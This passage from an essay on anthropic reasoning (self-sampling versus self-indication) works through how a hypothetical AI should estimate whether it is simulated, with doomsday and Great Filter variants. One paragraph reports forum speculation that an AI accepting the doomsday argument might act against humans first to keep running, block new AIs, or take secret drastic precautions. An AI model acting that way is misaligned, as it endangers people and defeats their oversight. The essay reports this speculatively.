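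A quick way to give up the third is for the unsimulated AI to apply narrow SSA afresh to its new evidence after the message. The other 99 no longer share its evidence, so they stop being its copies. N and R are then both 1 in each world, and heads gets 1/2. In the Sleeping Beauty literature, people who say 1/2 both before and after learning the day are called double halfers. They avoid the prediction about tonight's coin, but the AI then keeps the same credence in heads after learning something that, by its own earlier credences, was a hundred times likelier on tails than on heads. The figures for narrow SSA below assume updating in the usual way.

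Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues that Lewis can't consistently keep even the first 1/2. In the argument, Beauty has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coin lands. While she dreams, nothing she knows bears on the coin, so her credence in heads is 1/2. Part of that 1/2 belongs to "heads, and it is Tuesday". When the researchers wake her, she can rule that possibility out, because on heads they let her sleep through Tuesday. She loses some credence in heads and none in tails, so her credence in heads must fall below 1/2. If she gave each of the four combinations of day and coin 1/4 during the dream, it falls to exactly 1/3.

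The same thing can happen to the substation AI. Suppose the laboratory starts all 100 instances however the coin lands and lets each run for one second before any inputs arrive. If the coin landed tails, it then stops the 99 simulated ones. During that second there are 100 copies either way, so both rules assign probability 1/2 to heads and 1/200 to each of the 200 possible positions. When the inputs arrive, the AI can rule out the 99 positions in which the laboratory would have stopped it. That leaves 100 positions under heads and one under tails, so its credence in heads is 100/101. This is SIA's answer, but the AI reached it by starting from narrow SSA and updating normally.

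A defender of narrow SSA can reply that the original AI never had that first second. Ackermans considers a similar reply, that ideal reasoners have no credences while asleep, and objects that people usually think the rules of rational belief apply to things that are never awake, including AI systems. The reply is consistent, but it means that the AI's credence that it is simulated should be 0.98 if the laboratory started 99 instances and stopped them after a second, and 0.495 if it never started them. It is hard to see why that second should matter so much to an AI that is running now. Ackermans also discusses Schwarz's 2025 defence of Lewis, which recommends the credences with the highest average expected accuracy. Ackermans argues that this rule has very counterintuitive consequences too.

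### Thomas's argument from expected ratios

Birch objects that simulated people can't trust what they know about computers. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, tries to avoid this objection by first supposing that you are unsimulated. Your ordinary evidence about computers and civilisations is then evidence about the real ones, and you can use it to estimate how many simulated people there are for each unsimulated person. Thomas argues that if the expected ratio is high, you are probably simulated.

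In terms of copies, the result is:

odds of being simulated = expected value of S/B, given that you are unsimulated

The expectation here uses the AI's own credences after supposing that it is unsimulated, rather than its priors. The derivation is short.

1. Within any one world, the indifference rule makes being simulated S/B times as probable as being unsimulated.
2. So the AI's credence in "this world, and simulated" is S/B times its credence in "this world, and unsimulated".
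3. Add this up over all the worlds, and divide by the total credence in being unsimulated. The left side becomes the odds of being simulated, and the right side becomes the expected ratio.

This works if every world contains at least one unsimulated copy. Thomas proves only that the odds are at least as high as the expected ratio, because there could be worlds where everyone in the relevant group is simulated, and those worlds would raise the odds without affecting the ratio.

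Thomas's own example shows that the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people doesn't have to be *probably* high. It assumes that, if you are unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody simulates people like you and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the odds that you are simulated are at least 10 to 1. If being unsimulated in the world with simulations gets one unit of credence, then being unsimulated in the world without them gets nine and being simulated gets 100, which makes 100 units against 10.

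The coin example confirms the identity under both rules:

| | Narrow SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in heads, given unsimulated | 1/101 | 1/2 |
| Expected S/B, given unsimulated | 99 × 1/101 ≈ 0.98 | 99 × 1/2 = 49.5 |
| Credence in being simulated | 0.495 | 99/101 |
| Odds of being simulated | 0.495/0.505 ≈ 0.98 | 49.5 |

(Narrow SSA's odds happen to be the same number, 99/101, as SIA's credence. That is a coincidence of using a fair coin.)

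The identity holds for both rules because it only requires the AI to divide its credence equally within each world. Thomas (2021), in *Simulation expectation*, an earlier version of the paper, calls this requirement generally much weaker than SSA. The rules disagree about the first row of the table. An AI that supposes it is unsimulated and then uses the ordinary chance of heads gets SIA's answer, even if it doesn't invoke SIA. So Thomas's way of estimating the ratio isn't neutral between the rules, although the theorem is. A supporter of narrow SSA can accept the whole proof and still say that the expected ratio is low for an unsimulated observer.

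### Choosing the group to count

Humans must also decide whom to include in the ratio. Thomas starts with people living on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. As with Carlsmith's constraint on groups, any group will do if the evidence its description leaves out is more or less irrelevant to whether you are simulated. A very specific description of yourself leaves no evidence out but, as with the bookshelf, there may be no simulated people who fit it. A vaguer description ignores things you may know, such as that the universe is over ten billion years old and mostly lifeless, which few simulators would bother to reproduce. An AI with exact copies avoids this problem because the copies fit even a description that contains all its evidence.

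The same point explains why seeing simulations isn't always a reason to think you are in one. Bostrom has claimed that finding a secret laboratory that runs quadrillions of simulated worlds should make you confident that you are simulated. Thomas disagrees, since most simulated worlds probably don't contain simulations of their own. If the unsimulated world runs 100 simulations, each of those runs 100 more, and those run none, then 99% of all worlds contain no simulations.

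Seeing the simulations gives the substation AI a different kind of evidence from learning that the coin landed heads. If it learns only that the coin landed heads, its credence that it is simulated is 99/100 under either rule. Suppose it also gains access to the servers running the 99 copies, and only one simulated instance in a thousand would see something like that. Its odds of being simulated, which were 99 to 1, shrink by a factor of a thousand, and its credence falls to about 9%.

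### Carlsmith's objection

Carlsmith thinks Thomas learns the lesson of the simulation argument and then forgets it. Suppose the AI starts out certain that it is unsimulated, with a credence of 1% that the laboratory runs a million simulated copies and 99% that it runs none. Then it realises that it might be one of the copies. If there are a million of them, it must be a million times as likely to be simulated as to be the unsimulated one. Its credences have to change, because a million times 1% is far more than 1.

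Under Thomas's method, the AI keeps a ratio of 1 to 99 between its credence that it is unsimulated in a world full of simulations and its credence that it is unsimulated in a world with none. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated AIs is then 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, so the AI should be about 99.99% sure that it is simulated. Carlsmith objects that nothing requires the AI to keep the 1 to 99 ratio. It could leave 99% on there being no simulations and give nearly all of the remaining 1% to being simulated. Its credence that it is unsimulated in a world full of simulations would then be about one in a hundred million. These credences also satisfy Thomas's identity, since both sides equal about 0.01.

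Carlsmith is right that the identity permits this. But his alternative gives the same numbers as narrow SSA, and has the same consequences if the AI learns that it is unsimulated. If the fair coin replaces the 1%, an AI that adjusts its credences this way will be 99% sure of tails when the message arrives, even if nobody has tossed the coin. Carlsmith generally prefers SIA to SSA, and this sort of confidence is one of his main complaints about SSA. So in the coin example, at least, he has good reason to side with Thomas.

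Carlsmith's objection is stronger when the 1% is only a guess. He describes a world where simulations look hopelessly expensive, the government has promised never to run any, and an asteroid is about to kill everyone. Forecasters still allow a minute chance that all this is wrong and that humanity will run an astronomical number of simulations. By Thomas's reasoning, the people in this world should be nearly certain that they are simulated if that number is large enough. Carlsmith would rather conclude that, if they are unsimulated, the simulations are even less likely than the forecasters think. He admits that it is presumptuous to conclude this by reasoning alone, but finds it less so than the alternative.

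An AI that uses SIA can make the same move by lowering its prior. To bring the odds of being simulated down from 10,000 to 1 to about 1 to 100, it would have to cut its prior for the million copies from 1% to about one in a hundred million. It can't reasonably do that if it knows that the laboratory runs the copies only if it draws the one black ball from an urn of a hundred. If the 1% was a hunch about what some laboratory or later civilisation might do, the AI could more reasonably lower it, though it would still need a reason to be so confident that nobody will run the simulations.

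## Which observers the self-sampling rule counts

The 0.495 in the coin example came from narrow SSA, which puts only exact copies in the reference class. SSA doesn't require that choice, so the coin example has no single answer under SSA until the AI settles who else is in the class.

Suppose the class contains every observer. As before, the laboratory runs one unsimulated copy and adds 99 simulated copies if the coin lands heads. It now also runs 100 translation AIs whichever way the coin lands. These have no information about substations, so none of them is a copy.

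1. On heads the class has 200 members, and 100 of them are copies. The weight is 1/2 × 100/200 = 0.25.
2. On tails the class has 101 members, and one of them is a copy. The weight is 1/2 × 1/101, or about 0.005.
3. The credence in heads is 0.25/0.255, or about 0.98. On heads 99 of the 100 copies are simulated, so the AI's credence that it is simulated is about 0.97.

This is close to SIA's answer of 0.98. Adding more translation AIs would bring it closer, because the reference class would then be almost the same size in both worlds.

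Suppose the class includes townspeople instead of the translation AIs. Each substation supplies 1,000 people, who are simulated if the substation is. The class then has 100 × 1,001 = 100,100 members on heads and 1,001 on tails. One member in 1,001 is a copy in either case, so heads and tails get equal weights and the credence in being simulated returns to 0.495.

Finally, suppose there are no towns, but on heads the simulators also run 100,000 traffic-control AIs. The class again has 100,100 members on heads, but only one on tails, the substation AI itself. The odds on heads are therefore 1 to 1,001, and the AI's credence in being simulated falls to about 0.001.

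| Observers besides the copies | Copies' share of the class, heads | Copies' share of the class, tails | Credence in being simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.495 |
| 100 translation AIs in both worlds | 1/2 | 1/101 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 townspeople per copy | 1/1,001 | 1/1,001 | 0.495 |
| 100,000 traffic AIs on heads only | 1/1,001 | 1 | 0.001 |

SSA favours worlds where copies make up a large share of the reference class, however many copies there are. The general formula is:

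credence in being simulated (SSA) = E[S/R] / E[N/R]

If R equals N in every world, this is the formula for narrow SSA. If R is the same in every world, the Rs cancel and the formula becomes SIA's. Narrow SSA's cap, the prior probability that someone runs simulations, doesn't apply to wide SSA, as the example of the translation AIs shows.

### What an AI could put in the class

The simplest reference class contains only an observer's exact copies. Bostrom rejects it in *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, because it makes too much evidence uninformative. In Carlsmith's jacket example, someone in red should have a credence of 1/11 in heads, but self-sampling with this class leaves it at 1/2, because everyone in the class wears red whether the coin lands heads or tails.

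Bostrom is mainly worried about cosmology. We measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin. In a big enough universe, a few deluded observers will get that reading even if the true temperature is 3.1 kelvin and nearly everyone else measures it correctly. Under narrow SSA, our measurement is then no evidence against a 3.1-kelvin universe, since somebody makes it either way. An AI in a world with enough simulations would have the same problem using its voltmeter readings as evidence. So the 0.495 comes from a version of SSA that Bostrom thinks is unworkable.

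A slightly wider class would contain all instances of the AI's own model, including those translating letters or writing software. One point in its favour concerns a rule Bostrom considers, which is to reason in the way that would give the right answer to the largest expected fraction of the observers who reason that way. One of his difficulties is saying when two observers reason in the same way, and this is fairly easy for two instances running the same program. Brewer and colleagues explain the random draw similarly, by imagining a professor who writes a program to analyse its user's memories and can't predict which observer will use it. But with this class, the AI's credence that the substation is real depends partly on how many customers have hired its model to translate letters, which seems odd.

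The reference class might include all AIs, or humans too. Bostrom excludes rocks, partly because nobody could be unsure whether they were the person in one room or the rock in another. He treats chimpanzees and superintelligent computers as borderline cases. Brewer and colleagues think a class doesn't have to depend on consciousness, because it is just the set of things that one member can represent. For example, you can study one rock to learn about rocks. On this view, the AI can choose a class without first deciding whether it or anyone else is conscious.

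Including humans in the reference class can bring SSA's answer close to SIA's. For the AI with a credence of 1/1000 that its laboratory runs a million simulated copies, narrow SSA gave 0.001 and SIA gave 0.999. If the class also contains eight billion humans who exist whether or not the copies do, a million copies barely change its size, and SSA also gives about 0.999. The two rules give different answers again only if there are enough simulations to change the size of the class substantially. In that case, SSA's answer also depends on what else the simulators run.

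The AI could also count moments instead of observers. In one of Bostrom's examples, a man with severe amnesia spends two hours in one room and one hour in another, and at any moment he should have credence 2/3 that he is in the first. Bostrom suggests measuring moments by how much thinking takes place. A faster computer would then produce more moments per second, but replaying the same episode faster wouldn't change the total.

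With this way of counting, the AI's own past and future moments can serve as the outsiders. Suppose that each minute counts as one moment, that the unsimulated AI runs for a year, or 525,600 minutes, and that each simulated copy runs for only one of those minutes. During that minute there are 100 copies of the AI on heads and one on tails, counting the unsimulated AI. The other 525,599 minutes of the unsimulated AI's year are in the reference class either way, and like the translation AIs, they raise the credence in being simulated to 0.98. But if each simulated copy also runs for a full year, it adds its own 525,599 other minutes to the class, as each substation added its town, and the credence returns to 0.495. An AI that counts this way therefore has to know how long the laboratory runs its simulations.

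### The doomsday argument for an early AI

The choice of reference class also affects what an AI should believe about the future. Suppose an AI knows that it is roughly the millionth AI instance ever to run. It assigns a prior of 1% to a world where AI development stops after 10 million instances, and 99% to a world where it continues until 100 billion have run.

If the reference class is all AIs, and exactly one of them has this AI's evidence in each world, the weights are 0.01/10 million for development stopping early and 0.99/100 billion for it continuing. The AI's credence that development stops early rises from 1% to 99%. This is Leslie's argument about human extinction, applied to AIs instead of people.

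Gott's version doesn't need a list of worlds. A random member of a series has a 95% chance of not being in the first 5%, so the AI should be 95% confident that the total will be less than 20 times its own position in the series. Brewer and colleagues note that most Bayesian analyses reach effectively the same conclusion. If the number of AIs that have ever run kept doubling every year, it would pass 20 times the present number in a little over four years, but each doubling has about an even chance of being the last.

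The class determines what the AI should expect to end. If it counts only instances of its own model, it should expect the company to retire the model soon, which is probably true and not very alarming. If it counts all AIs, it should expect something to stop people from running them. If it counts humans too, its rank is about 60 billion, and the 95% limit becomes 1.2 trillion. If the number of AIs started at a million and doubled every year, the total would take about 20 years to reach that limit. Brewer and colleagues make the same point about nested classes such as *Homo sapiens* and the genus *Homo*, where the broader class gives you a higher birth rank and so a more optimistic forecast for that class.

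People in online forums have discussed what an AI might do if it accepted this argument, though they acknowledge that they are speculating. An AI that wanted to keep running might conclude that humans were about to shut AIs down, and act against them first. It might also try to stop humans from building more AIs, because there could then be few AIs in total even if it ran for a long time. A well-meaning AI that counted humans in its reference class might greatly overestimate the risk of human extinction and take drastic precautions, perhaps in secret, because humans who left AIs out of the class wouldn't share its estimate.

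One reply is that the first AI would know it was first, so it couldn't treat itself as a random choice. A supporter of SSA can answer, as Bostrom does about the urn, that a ball is still a random draw after you have read its number. SIA avoids the problem by cancelling the shift.

Another approach, anthropic decision theory, tells an agent how to act, given its preferences, without first assigning a credence to which observer it is. According to a LessWrong post, *doomsday argument for anthropic decision theory*, there is no real doomsday argument in this theory. The preferences of average utilitarians, who want to raise average welfare, produce effects similar to that argument's. A benefit to one person raises the average less when there are more people, so an average utilitarian may give less weight to a crowded future without thinking it any less likely.

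The argument misleads AIs that run early in a long series. Suppose a trillion AIs will eventually run, and each expects the total to be below 20 times its own rank. The first 50 billion would be wrong, and the other 95% would be right. Brewer and colleagues don't think cases like this refute the method, because any statistical method will mislead someone with unusual data. For example, someone from Monaco who knew nothing about the sizes of countries could start with a flat prior and reasonably end up 75% confident that Monaco has more people than the United States. They add that strong priors are harder to shift. This is a fair defence of SSA as a rule, but the argument still misleads the AIs people are building now if they are among the first 5%.

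An AI that might be simulated also can't be sure of its rank. Suppose that in the world with 100 billion AIs, 10,000 are simulated copies of this early one. The early AI and its copies then make up 10,001 of the 100 billion, almost exactly the same share as one out of 10 million. The doomsday shift disappears, and the AI's credence that development continues returns to 99%. But nearly all of that 99% is credence that it is one of the simulated copies, so the AI can stop expecting AI development to end but has to believe that it is almost certainly simulated.

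### Is the choice arbitrary?

Carlsmith mainly objects that nobody can say what would make one reference class correct and another wrong. SSA doesn't rule out a class made up of himself, Winston Churchill and the pigs from the film *Babe*. He thinks the least arbitrary choice for someone who accepts SSA is to include all observers, but even that requires deciding what an observer is and why galaxies and electrons don't qualify. He finds intermediate classes worse, because people mostly seem to draw them to get the answers they want.

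Bostrom accepts that the choice of which observers to count may never be fully objective. He compares it to the choice of priors, where reasonable people can also disagree within limits. He sees no reason to expect more agreement about which observer you are than about what the world is like. Carlsmith thinks the comparison helps but considers a second subjective element a drawback, especially when nobody can explain what it represents. Two AIs with the same priors and evidence could still disagree indefinitely about whether they were simulated.

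Bostrom also allows the class to change with the AI's situation, so the AI could leave out the simulated copies once the laboratory tells it that it is unsimulated. This gives the double halfers the answer they want. Bostrom justifies the change by arguing that when the message arrives, the AI gains a fact and also stops being an observer who doesn't know whether it is simulated, so he thinks it needn't simply update its old credences.

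Carlsmith tests this on two cases in which God tosses a coin and you see that your jacket is red. In the first, God creates one person in a red jacket on heads, and one in red and a million in blue on tails. In the second, he creates a million people either way. On heads they all get red jackets, while on tails one gets red and the rest get blue. Bostrom wants to be able to assign heads a probability of 1/2 in the first case, but he needs near certainty of heads in the second, or the problem with cosmology returns. If the reference class is people who know they are in red, the probability of heads is 1/2 in both cases. If it is everyone, heads is nearly certain in both. Bostrom would therefore have to use different classes for two almost identical cases to get both answers. Carlsmith allows that he may have misread Bostrom, but if he hasn't, the choice of class seems to do nothing except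 produce the answer Bostrom wants.

Brewer and colleagues make the more ambitious argument that the choice of class doesn't affect any substantive conclusion, as long as the class is large enough for the question. Their example is Alice, who was born in Wales and wants to know what share of people in the United Kingdom are Welsh. The class must include at least the whole United Kingdom. If she widens it to the world, the Welsh share of the class becomes the share of the world's people who live in the United Kingdom multiplied by the share of those who are Welsh. Her birthplace is evidence about both shares. If her prior beliefs about them are independent, she can update each one separately, and widening the class doesn't change what she concludes about the United Kingdom.

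The traffic AIs don't meet this condition. The coin determines both what fraction of the copies are simulated and what fraction of the class are copies, so the AI's beliefs about the two can't be independent. Brewer and colleagues give a formula for dependent priors in an appendix, with an extra term for the expected value of the other fractions. Here that term is 1/1,001 on heads and 1 on tails, which accounts for the entire drop from 0.495 to 0.001.

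Brewer and colleagues could answer that a class of copies is too small for a question about this coin, because the coin also decides how many traffic AIs exist. Suppose the class does have to include the traffic AIs, and that eight billion humans also exist however the coin lands. If the AI leaves the humans out of the class, its credence that it is simulated is 0.001. If it includes them, copies are about 100 in eight billion on heads and one in eight billion on tails, and the credence rises to 0.98. Both classes contain everyone whose existence depends on the coin, so requiring a large enough class doesn't settle which to use. Brewer and colleagues describe their argument as intuitive and leave a formal theory for later work. They also say that dependent priors are the norm in problems of this kind, so the exception covers most such problems.

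Some people would rather drop the classes, as the title of the essay *Anthropics without Reference Classes* suggests. Although SIA doesn't use them, anyone applying it must still decide which observers have the same evidence as the AI and how to count them, and Carlsmith admits this raises somewhat similar problems. But the translation AIs, townspeople and traffic AIs don't affect SIA's answer, which is 0.98 in every row of the table.

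## Why self-indication favours the most numerous simulations

So far the substation AI has considered only one possible simulator, its laboratory. If there could be several, the AI can also ask which is most likely to be running it. The number of copies each simulator runs affects the answer in two ways, and SSA and SIA agree about only one of them.

Self-sampling (SSA) and self-indication agree when the AI knows what its world contains. Suppose it knows that there is one unsimulated copy of it, that a testing laboratory runs 1,000 simulated copies, and that a superintelligence in a distant galaxy runs a billion. Under both rules, the AI should be about 99.9999% confident that the superintelligence is running it. Even narrow SSA favours the simulator with the most copies once the AI knows that all the copies exist.

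*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) applies similar reasoning to humans. It discusses the idea that advanced civilisations are lying dormant until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. If so, far more computation could take place in the distant future than now, and some of it might be used to simulate history. The paper suggests that both SIA and SSA may then support the view that we are in one of those simulations.

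Self-sampling and self-indication give different answers when the AI doesn't know which simulators exist. Suppose it is considering three possible worlds, each with one unsimulated copy of the AI. In the first, nobody simulates the AI. In the second, a tester runs 1,000 simulated copies. In the third, which the AI thinks is very unlikely, a distant simulator runs a billion.

| World | Prior p | N | SIA weight p × N | Credence under SIA | Credence under narrow SSA |
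|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulations | 0.89999 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.00009 | 0.9 |
| Tester | 0.1 | 1,001 | 100.1 | 0.0099 | 0.1 |
| Distant simulator | 0.00001 | 1,000,000,001 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.00001 |

The distant simulator has a prior 10,000 times smaller than the tester's but runs a million times as many copies, so SIA makes it about 100 times as probable as the tester. Under narrow SSA, the tester remains 10,000 times as probable as the distant simulator. An AI using narrow SSA has a credence of about 0.1 that it is simulated, and if it is, it can assume that it is in an ordinary test.

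As before, adding eight billion humans to the reference class in every world brings SSA close to SIA, and the distant simulator has a probability of about 99% under both.

SIA ranks worlds by prior probability times the number of copies of the AI, so a mistake about that number can change which simulator is most probable. If the distant simulator runs only a million copies, its weight drops to 10 and the tester is ten times as probable as the distant simulator. The AI may know much about its own laboratory's budget, but it probably knows almost nothing about the distant simulator's. The distant simulator might also have chosen the number of copies to sway an AI that uses SIA.

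Being unsure of the number of copies doesn't help much, because SIA uses the expected number. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that the distant simulator, if it exists, runs only 1,000 copies, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it runs a billion. The expected number is still about 10 million, which gives the distant simulator a weight of about 100, the same as the tester's.

### Large budgets and cheap simulations

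If a simulator devotes a fixed amount of computation to copies, the number of copies is that amount divided by the computation each copy needs. SIA therefore favours hypotheses on which simulators have a lot of computing power and each simulation needs little of it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) note in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that the possibility of future technology allowing arbitrarily large amounts of computation can dominate the whole calculation under SIA, even if you assign it only a small probability.

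Short simulations cost less, so the laboratory can run more of them on the same budget. Suppose it can afford either 1,000 simulations that each last a year, or 525.6 million that each load the AI's stored memories and run for one minute. An AI wondering about its situation at noon today has one copy in each year-long simulation that reaches noon today, and one in each one-minute simulation of that moment. If the two plans have equal priors, SIA makes the plan with short simulations 525,600 times as probable as the other, whereas narrow SSA leaves them equally probable. But if the AI knows that the laboratory spent half its budget on each kind, both rules favour being in a short simulation by 525,600 to 1. An AI that concludes it is in a short simulation should expect the simulation to end within the minute.

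Simulators can also leave things out. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* suggests that most simulated civilisations live in simulations where outer space is fake, since faking it takes much less computation. The post adds that this isn't certain, because a few simulations with a lot of real-looking space might each contain a huge number of civilisations.

Cutting costs helps only if the simulated instances still have the same evidence as the AI. Suppose a cheaper method allows ten times as many simulations, but 99% of them show an obvious error that is absent from the AI's evidence. Only 1% of the simulated instances are then copies of the AI, so the cheaper method produces a tenth as many copies as the original method.

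As with the translation AIs, observers who aren't copies of this AI make no difference under SIA. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2002) defends SIA with an example about our position in the galaxy. In the example, planets are common only in a particular ring of the galaxy under one theory, and everywhere under another. If the theories have equal priors and you don't know where you are, SIA strongly favours the second, which implies more observers. Once you learn that you live in the ring, the theories become equally likely again, because they imply the same number of observers there. Similarly, SIA gives no more weight to a simulator that runs a billion different AIs alongside the copies of this AI than to one that runs only the copies.

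SIA therefore favours simulators with an odd fixation on the AI in question. A comment on *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* gives an extreme example with two hypotheses, one that Earth is certain to have life and no other planet has any, and the other that every planet has a 50% chance of life. If the priors are equal, SIA makes the first twice as probable as the second, although the second implies far more life. Hypotheses that single out one planet have low priors, which limits the effect. Carlsmith, who credits Shulman with the idea, writes that for humans, SIA may make it overwhelmingly probable that a maximally powerful civilisation is spending nearly all its resources on simulating us in particular.

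### The Great Filter

A dispute about aliens shows how much simulations can change what SIA implies. We see no sign of civilisations spreading through space, so something must make it extremely unlikely that any given piece of dead matter will lead to a civilisation that spreads. The economist Robin Hanson called this the Great Filter. It could be behind us, perhaps because life rarely starts, or ahead of us, if civilisations like ours nearly always die out or fail to spread.

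Grace (2010) argued in *SIA doomsday* that SIA implies the filter is probably ahead. Grace's illustration has three planets, three stages of life and three equally likely worlds. One planet reaches the final stage in every world, and the worlds differ in where the other two stop. If they stop just before spreading through space, three civilisations reach our stage, compared with one in each of the other worlds, so SIA gives that world a credence of 3/5. With a realistic number of planets, an enormous number of civilisations would reach our stage in that world, and the filter would almost certainly be ahead.

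Hanson had used SIA to reject the ordinary doomsday argument. In *Very Bad News*, he accepted Grace's argument and said he had drastically raised his estimate of the risk to humanity's existence.

*SIA won't doom you* objects that Grace's argument fails as first presented, because arguments about the filter depend on time and we know roughly how old our galaxy is. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates of human survival and travel speed*, include time in the calculation. They count only civilisations at our stage that appear 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang and see an empty sky. Their number is proportional to how often civilisations appear, multiplied by the fraction of space that expanding civilisations haven't yet filled. SIA then favours worlds where civilisations like ours are common, but not so common that we should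 have seen one spreading. *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raised another objection but withdrew it, concluding that Grace's argument works if you ignore simulations.

Grace's argument assumes that observers at our stage exist only in civilisations that haven't yet spread. Mark Xu and Carl Shulman argued in 2021 that a civilisation that had spread could simulate vast numbers of people who seem to themselves to be at our stage. Suppose it simulates a trillion times as many of these people as would exist if civilisations were common but all failed to spread. SIA then favours the world with the simulations by a trillion to one, other things being equal. Xu and Shulman conclude that SIA favours our being in a simulation run by a civilisation that has spread. They are working out what SIA implies and don't endorse it.

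Shulman and Bostrom had already given a shorter version of this argument. They explain that SIA favours civilisations being common enough to claim most of the resources suitable for computing. Beyond that point, extra civilisations hardly increase the number of simulations. But if nearly all civilisations die out at our stage, many of those resources may go unclaimed, which under SIA counts against Grace's conclusion.

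Suppose that in each of Grace's three worlds, the one civilisation that reaches the final stage simulates 1,000 civilisations with the same evidence as ours.

| Where the other two planets stop | Unsimulated civilisations at our stage | Credence under SIA | With simulated ones included | Credence under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before life starts | 1 | 20% | 1,001 | 33.3% |
| Before civilisation | 1 | 20% | 1,001 | 33.3% |
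| Before spreading through space | 3 | 60% | 1,003 | 33.4% |

There are so many simulations that the difference between one and three barely affects the credences, which go back to about a third each. Under SIA, we should now be about 99.8% confident that we are simulated, but we have almost no reason to favour one location for the filter in the unsimulated world over another. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a study of civilisations that expand and take over space, similarly reports that SIA no longer implies doom once the model includes simulations of people like us.

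Commenters on Xu and Shulman's post pointed out that this isn't much comfort. If we are unsimulated, we can ignore the simulated civilisations, so the ratio returns to 1:1:3 and the filter is probably ahead of us. If we are simulated, we probably still won't spread through space, because simulating an early civilisation takes far fewer resources than simulating one that has reached the stars. The simulators may switch us off first. One commenter therefore thinks that simulation explains how doom might happen and doesn't refute Grace. Another suggests that aliens might run many simulations of dangerous periods in history to find out how often civilisations survive, in which case many simulated civilisations would see their world end.

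These objections don't change Xu and Shulman's calculation, but they show that what it means in practice depends on which possibility you care about. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* considers a 1% chance that 1% of civilisations each run a billion simulations of civilisations like ours. The expected number is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 100,000 simulated civilisations for each unsimulated one. The post still suggests that someone who wants to do the most good might focus more on the unsimulated case, because an unsimulated civilisation can affect far more of the future.

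Rejecting SIA may not avoid the conclusion that there is a late filter either. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, Grace reports arguing in a thesis that SSA also implies the obstacles ahead of us are larger than we would otherwise think.

### When the expected number is infinite

The example with the tester and the distant simulator has a definite answer because it considers at most a billion copies. The AI could also consider worlds with 10 billion copies, or 10 trillion, and SIA gives these worlds little weight only if their priors shrink fast enough as the number of copies grows.

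Suppose the AI's prior for a world with N copies is proportional to 1/N². This sounds cautious. It gives a probability of about 61% to there being just one copy, and only about 0.06% to there being more than 1,000. But SIA multiplies each prior by N, which leaves weights proportional to 1/N, and the total

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

grows without limit. The AI can't divide each weight by the total to get a credence, so SIA gives no answer at all. The same happens with any prior that falls no faster than 1/N². If the prior falls like 1/N³, the weights fall like 1/N², their total is finite, and SIA works normally.

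Setting a maximum number of copies to avoid this problem makes SIA's answer depend on the maximum. With the 1/N² prior and a maximum of a billion copies, SIA gives a credence of about 35% to there being 1,000 copies or fewer. With a maximum of 10¹⁰⁰, that credence drops to about 3%. Narrow SSA gives over 99.9% in both cases.

Physics might limit the number of simulations, since only so much energy and matter is within anyone's reach. But the AI would need to know the physics of the simulator's world, which could be quite different from the world it observes. Some enormous numbers are also easy to describe. Carlsmith imagines someone proposing that your closet contains a Graham's number of copies of you, a number far too large to write out in ordinary digits. The hypothesis takes only a few words to state, so a prior based on simplicity won't make it improbable enough to offset the number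 of copies.

Carlsmith compares this to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over your wallet. Ordinary expected-value reasoning has the same problem, yet people don't conclude that they should stop trying to save lives. This is a reasonable defence of using SIA where the numbers are modest. It doesn't help an AI decide how much credence to give a distant simulator, because the numbers there may be large and nobody knows their upper limit.

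### Infinitely many copies

Some worlds might contain infinitely many copies. In an email to Hanson, *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, Bostrom (1998) objects that SIA makes an infinite universe certain as long as one is possible. Hanson had answered that this requires a prior above zero, and that a probability of one isn't quite the same as certainty. Shulman and Bostrom include the condition about the prior, stating that if you assign any positive prior to there being infinitely many observers like you, SIA raises it to 1. They cite Bostrom and Ćirković's *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, which argues that Olum's defence of SIA fails.

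Under SIA, you then have to compare one infinite world with another. Carlsmith imagines that God has a button that creates infinitely many copies of you, and presses it once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Two infinite sets of copies contain no more copies than one, so it isn't clear whether SIA should favour tails. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* (Gunter, 2019) discusses the same difficulty, that you can't compare two hypotheses by counting if both imply infinitely many observers with your experience.

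Even within one infinite world, the ratio of S to B may be undefined. In an endless row of laboratories, each with one unsimulated copy and nine simulated ones, counting laboratory by laboratory suggests that 90% of the copies are simulated. But you could also match every unsimulated copy with exactly one simulated copy, taken from anywhere in the row, and have none of either kind left over, which suggests 50%. To choose between these figures, the AI needs a measure, a rule for how much each observer counts. Shulman and Bostrom note that both SSA and SIA need one.

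SSA also has a problem, which Carlsmith points out, citing Grace: it can make an observer certain that the world is finite. Suppose the reference class contains all observers and the AI learns enough to narrow down who it is to a finite number of them. In an infinite world, those candidates are a zero share of all observers, so SSA gives that world no weight. An AI could therefore be certain, without any astronomical evidence, that the world is infinite if it uses SIA or finite if it uses SSA.

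### What counts as one copy?

All these calculations assume that the AI can count its copies, but people disagree about what to count. The AI might count runs of a program or moments of experience, or measure the amount of computation.

Suppose the distant simulator needs to know how a billion simulated substations would fare. The AI is deterministic and receives the same inputs at each one, so the simulator could compute the AI's response once and send the same command to all of them. The definition used so far counts running AIs, which means there would be only one simulated copy of the AI for all billion substations.

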